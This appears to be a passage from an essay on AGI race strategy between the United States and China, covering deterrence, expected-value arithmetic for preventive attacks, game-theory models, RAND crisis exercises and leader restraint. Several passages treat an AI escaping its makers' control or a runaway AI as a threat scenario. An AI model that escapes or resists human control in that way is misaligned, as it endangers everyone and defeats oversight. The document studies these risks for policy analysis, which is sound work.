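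The defender can also make the attack harder fairly cheaply by building decoys. If it builds four convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker has to destroy 1,000 targets instead of 200. Decoys work against missile defence too, because without air resistance in space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can test its sensors on its own submarines, but it can't find out whether they work against the whole enemy fleet without starting the war.

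This argument assumes the outcomes are independent, but they may not be. A flaw in the network that sends launch orders could disable every launcher at once, and a new way of detecting submarines might find all of them. An early AGI would probably help an attacker most with software attacks. A country can reduce this danger by keeping several separate ways to send launch orders, including some that use no computers.

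Fearon is also sceptical about superintelligence itself, and asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that people can't currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Nobody could have described a virus before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They also quote a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

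I think both sides have a point, because they are discussing different systems. Nobody can calculate what a superintelligence could do to a submarine fleet. An early AGI in a slow takeoff is much easier to reason about. It would have to work through sensors, factories and missiles that take years to build, and the defender could use an AGI nearly as good to design countermeasures. Fearon is probably right there. AI may even make some nuclear forces easier to protect, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge.

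If governments believed him, they would also have less reason to sabotage each other, because China or the United States could let the other reach AGI first without losing its ability to retaliate. But a government that expects a rival's AI to escape control and kill everyone would still have a motive to attack, because its missiles deter the rival's government but not the AI.

### When an attack would be worth the risk

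Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined the danger of preventive attack in a 2025 working paper for RAND. Rendall and colleagues cite it to support their view that neither the United States nor China is likely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

A simple calculation shows what a government would have to believe before it attacked. Let *L* be the loss if the rival succeeds, *W* the cost of a nuclear war and *C* the cost of the attack itself. If the attack cuts the risk of the loss from *r*<sub>0</sub> to *r*<sub>1</sub> and adds a chance *q* of nuclear war, it is worthwhile only if

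(*r*<sub>0</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>) × *L* > *q* × *W* + *C*

Suppose the loss is 100, compared with 300 for a nuclear war and 1 for the attack itself. Cutting the risk from 30% to 20% is worth 10. Subtracting 1 for the attack leaves 9, which is 3% of 300, so the government should attack only if it thinks the chance of starting a nuclear war is below 3%. If the attack removed the risk entirely, it would be worth 30, and the government could accept a nearly 10% chance of nuclear war.

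| Assumptions | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| Risk falls from 30% to 20%; loss 100; war 300 | 3.0% |
| Risk falls from 30% to zero | 9.7% |
| Risk was really 15%, and falls to 10% | 1.3% |
| War costs 1,000 instead of 300 | 0.9% |
| Loss is as bad as the war: both 300 | 9.7% |

Except where stated, each row keeps the assumptions of the first, and the attack always costs 1. The numbers are invented, and no government could measure the real ones, but they help clarify some of the disagreements. Whether the attack works matters as much as how dangerous the rival is, so the short delays in Iran are a strong reason not to attack, even for someone who accepts the worst forecasts about AI. A government that considers defeat as bad as nuclear war will accept more than three times as much risk as one that considers it a third as bad. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold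 War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials in an AI race will reason the same way.

The risk of nuclear war accumulates with repeated attacks. If each attack carries a 3% chance of nuclear war and the attacker needs ten to hold back a rival, the chance that at least one leads to nuclear war is about 26%. A leader who considers each attack separately might approve all ten without considering the combined risk.

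The calculation must also include the danger of doing nothing. If the rival's success might lead to nuclear war, *q* should include only the extra risk from attacking. People who favour a pivotal act tend to do so largely because they think waiting is also very dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to think governments will not attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's programme may not be feasible, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would succeed. But states have gone to war before because they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two. If war means a loss of 300,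 accepting a one-in-three risk of it makes sense only if doing so averts a loss of more than 100.

In their view, an obvious intelligence explosion would make an attack much more likely. Governments would no longer hold back out of disbelief, and those that had ignored the problem for years might have to decide within weeks. Taiwan is another danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. A Chinese blockade would put pressure on American AI companies without any attack on a data centre, and the United States might come to Taiwan's defence. The AI race could then help start a war that also had other causes.

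### Three games with different answers

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root (2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both economies would grow most if the countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

In an example with my own numbers, each country gets 3 if both cooperate. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets 1. Each country does better by committing sabotage, whether the other cooperates (4 instead of 3) or also commits sabotage (1 instead of 0). So both commit sabotage and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

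Now suppose every act of sabotage also risks a war, and the saboteur subtracts 2 from its payoff to account for this. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is then worth 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Sabotaging a hostile one is worth −1, less than the 0 from cooperating. Both countries should now cooperate. In this example, fear of escalation ends the mutual sabotage once each side subtracts more than 1. In practice, this depends on how each government rates the risk, and covert hacking may look very low-risk until something goes wrong.

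Root then makes the game more realistic by adding "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which often helps players to cooperate. Root's last version adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, AI with the wrong goals, or the spread of AGI to others. Those dangers could give the two countries a reason to cooperate on keeping AGI from spreading.

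Another RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches a related result. According to the economist David Tan, it finds that safe development can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI would outweigh the advantage of being first. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because neither country wants to race if it trusts the other not to.

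Tan himself is much more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) studies two players who are already racing and must decide when to deploy an AGI. He assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, the loser gets almost nothing, and a disaster would hurt both equally, whoever caused it.

In a simplified version of his argument, the winner gets 100, second place gets nothing, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that gives each player −1,000. A player who deploys first can expect 80 from the prize and −200 from the disaster, or −120 overall. A player who lets the rival deploy first faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize, so it can expect −200, which is worse than deploying first.

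The difference between the two outcomes is 80, and it stays at 80 even if the harm from the disaster is a million. The disaster hurts a player equally in both cases, so its size doesn't affect the choice between them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. He uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect a net loss from doing so. In the simplified example, the region begins when the harm exceeds 400, and a worse disaster puts more races inside it. Tan also expects smaller accidents to be useless as warnings, because the prize for winning would be as large as before.

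Tan's result depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy. If both players could hold back, each would get zero, which is far better than −120, and the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. Tan says this is why his result differs from that of Abraham and colleagues, who model the choice made before a race begins. His players are already racing, and each assumes the other will accelerate.

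The result also requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys. If dropping out lets the rival slow down and cut its chance of disaster from 20% to 10%, then dropping out is worth −100, which is better than the −120 from deploying first. The winner-takes-all assumption is also doubtful in a slow takeoff. A country seven months behind with a working nuclear deterrent would probably keep its independence and much of its economy, and a smaller gap between first and second place gives countries less reason to race.

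Tan proposes two ways out of the suicide region. Governments could make developers liable for a disaster, so that they would again weigh a harm that had cancelled out of their calculations. With two players, the liability would have to equal the harm to both. Developers could also promise in advance to share the prize if they win. Neither proposal would be easy to carry out between the United States and China, since no court could collect damages from the winner, and the loser would have to trust the winner's promise.

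Players in Tan's model can only deploy or wait. If they could also sabotage each other, the loss from the disaster would no longer cancel out. In the example, a player who lets the rival deploy loses 200. An attack that stopped the rival for good would avoid this loss if the attacker then held back as well. If the loss from the disaster were 10,000, the attack would avoid a loss of 2,000. The more people fear AI, the more attractive it becomes to attack someone else's project, but this fear doesn't slow down their own. This combination is more dangerous than a race or a dispute over sabotage alone.

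### What players do in an imagined crisis

A game-theoretic model assumes that each country knows what it wants and calculates correctly. In a crisis exercise, people have to argue about an unclear situation instead. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of these exercises for officials, company leaders, academics and foreign partners.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and somebody plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. The participants receive a scenario that is both an immediate crisis and a sign of where AI is heading. They have to work out what it means and recommend what the government should do. RAND's Rich Girven describes 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, with titles such as "Cyber Surprise" and "Robot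 Insurgency".

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots", the scenario closest to a race between two great powers. Players couldn't check whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, but those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response than those who didn't. This matches the calculation above, in which a greater loss justifies a greater risk.

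RAND ran the crisis exercise "Robot Insurgency" four times, and the players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed for the crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) found that these responses were incompatible with one another. A government that suspects a foreign state may threaten that state, while one that suspects a runaway AI may need the same state's help to shut the AI down. If it guesses wrong, it could threaten the country whose cooperation it needs most. The victim of a covert attack on an AI project would face the same problem, especially if the saboteur had made the damage look like an accident.

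The players in these exercises recommend an American response, but no team plays the Chinese officials who would decide how to react, so RAND's results bear only on the first step of an escalation. The players also have only two hours, which is very short, though it may be realistic for the first meeting in a crisis.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes another game, a board game usually played by four teams, in which players represent AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. The game's developers found that companies tended to emphasise safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". According to the game's developers, this concern has grown over time.

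The attackers in those games were the countries that were behind. A pivotal act is an attack by the leader, but the leader can't assume that only it will consider attacking. In a slow takeoff, a rival has months or years to notice that it is losing and act first.

According to a critique in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, most wargames described as analytic have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables. Even the players' backgrounds can bias the result. Results from only a few runs are also imprecise. If none of six groups chose to attack, the true share of such groups that would attack could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. With 52 runs of one scenario, the limit would fall to about 6%, but RAND's 52 runs were spread over nine scenarios. No number of runs can show that real officials would behave like the players, who know that nobody will die if they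 are wrong.

Exercises are better at revealing how people reach a decision. Contributors to War on the Rocks argue that much of their value comes from players describing their reasoning and the group pressure afterwards. For example, a debriefing might show that a team ignored a warning because it disliked the source, or that its most confident member persuaded the rest to be more aggressive. Officials can learn from this without knowing how often it would happen. CNAS recommends an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI, which would be useful mainly in this way. It could expose missing intelligence or a plan that nobody knows how to end, but a president could not learn from it how likely China was to retaliate.

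CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* doubts the general claim that AI makes accidental escalation more likely, arguing that it has had little testing. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. AI might give leaders better information, help them monitor agreements, and be less prone to the emotions and errors that have led people to war. These benefits seem most likely if both countries have similar systems and trust what the systems report, but a country whose AI had just been sabotaged would have neither a comparable system nor trust in its reports.

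### Restraint by the leader

If an attack is so dangerous, the leader could instead try to make its rivals less afraid, as Rendall and colleagues recommend for the United States. They argue that racing risks losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of AI altogether, and that China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first.

Their evidence is that China doesn't talk publicly as if it were in such a race, or keep its AI work as secret as countries kept their weapons work in the nuclear arms race. They cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for dominance comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Many of them work in the technology industry, which has an interest in exaggerating the threat. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since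 it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China.

China's alarm over Mythos suggests that this picture may already be out of date. But China was reacting to an American advance, which fits the warning that China may start racing if it believes the United States is racing.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed the opposite policy in 2024. He urged the United States to compete hard for a healthy lead, use part of it to make AI safe, and negotiate an international safety agreement from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume China would not start a preventive war before the United States succeeded. The United States would then have to intimidate China into an agreement, or disarm it and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. They also doubt that an American government bent on dominance would use its lead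 to work on safety.

Their more modest proposal is that the United States should do more research on AI safety and share the results, even if nobody else does. During the Cold War it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if a rogue Soviet officer couldn't launch a missile. In the same way, no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States and China could also do some of the research together, starting by inviting Chinese experts to existing international meetings.

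The comparison is good but incomplete. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, but a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, to armies as well as companies, so the United States might hesitate to share its best methods. It could begin by sharing ways to test for dangerous behaviour, which would help a rival less.

Restraint would also lower the nuclear risk that a rival could justify, if the rival believed in it. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that American AI will cause them a loss of 100, and an attack would remove the danger entirely. With the earlier values for losses, they could justify a nuclear risk of almost 10%. If American restraint convinced them that the chance was only 10%, the acceptable risk would fall to 3%. Convincing them would be difficult because a company can announce that it has slowed down and keep its best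 model secret. The leading American companies do have models that they haven't released.

Frelinger and Mueller argue that the United States should prepare for a bad outcome whether or not anyone shows restraint. Their strategy is to make the country's AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to leave decision-makers as many options as possible.

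Such preparations make an attack harder to justify. Before counting the risk of nuclear war, an attack that cuts the risk from 30% to 20% is worth 9 after subtracting its other downsides. If better defences could cut the risk to 22% with equal downsides, they would be worth 7 and have no chance of starting a war. The attack would be better by only 2, which justifies a nuclear risk of less than 0.7%. However, defences against hacking or missiles would do little about a foreign AI that its makers could not control.

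Restraint between two governments would not settle the matter permanently either. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people eventually build superintelligence on widely available computers. Herd likewise fears that AGI will spread until somebody uses it to take over. Rendall and colleagues think steering AI towards forms that favour defenders may be more feasible than continuing to restrict it, but they concede that nobody yet knows whether or how this can be done.
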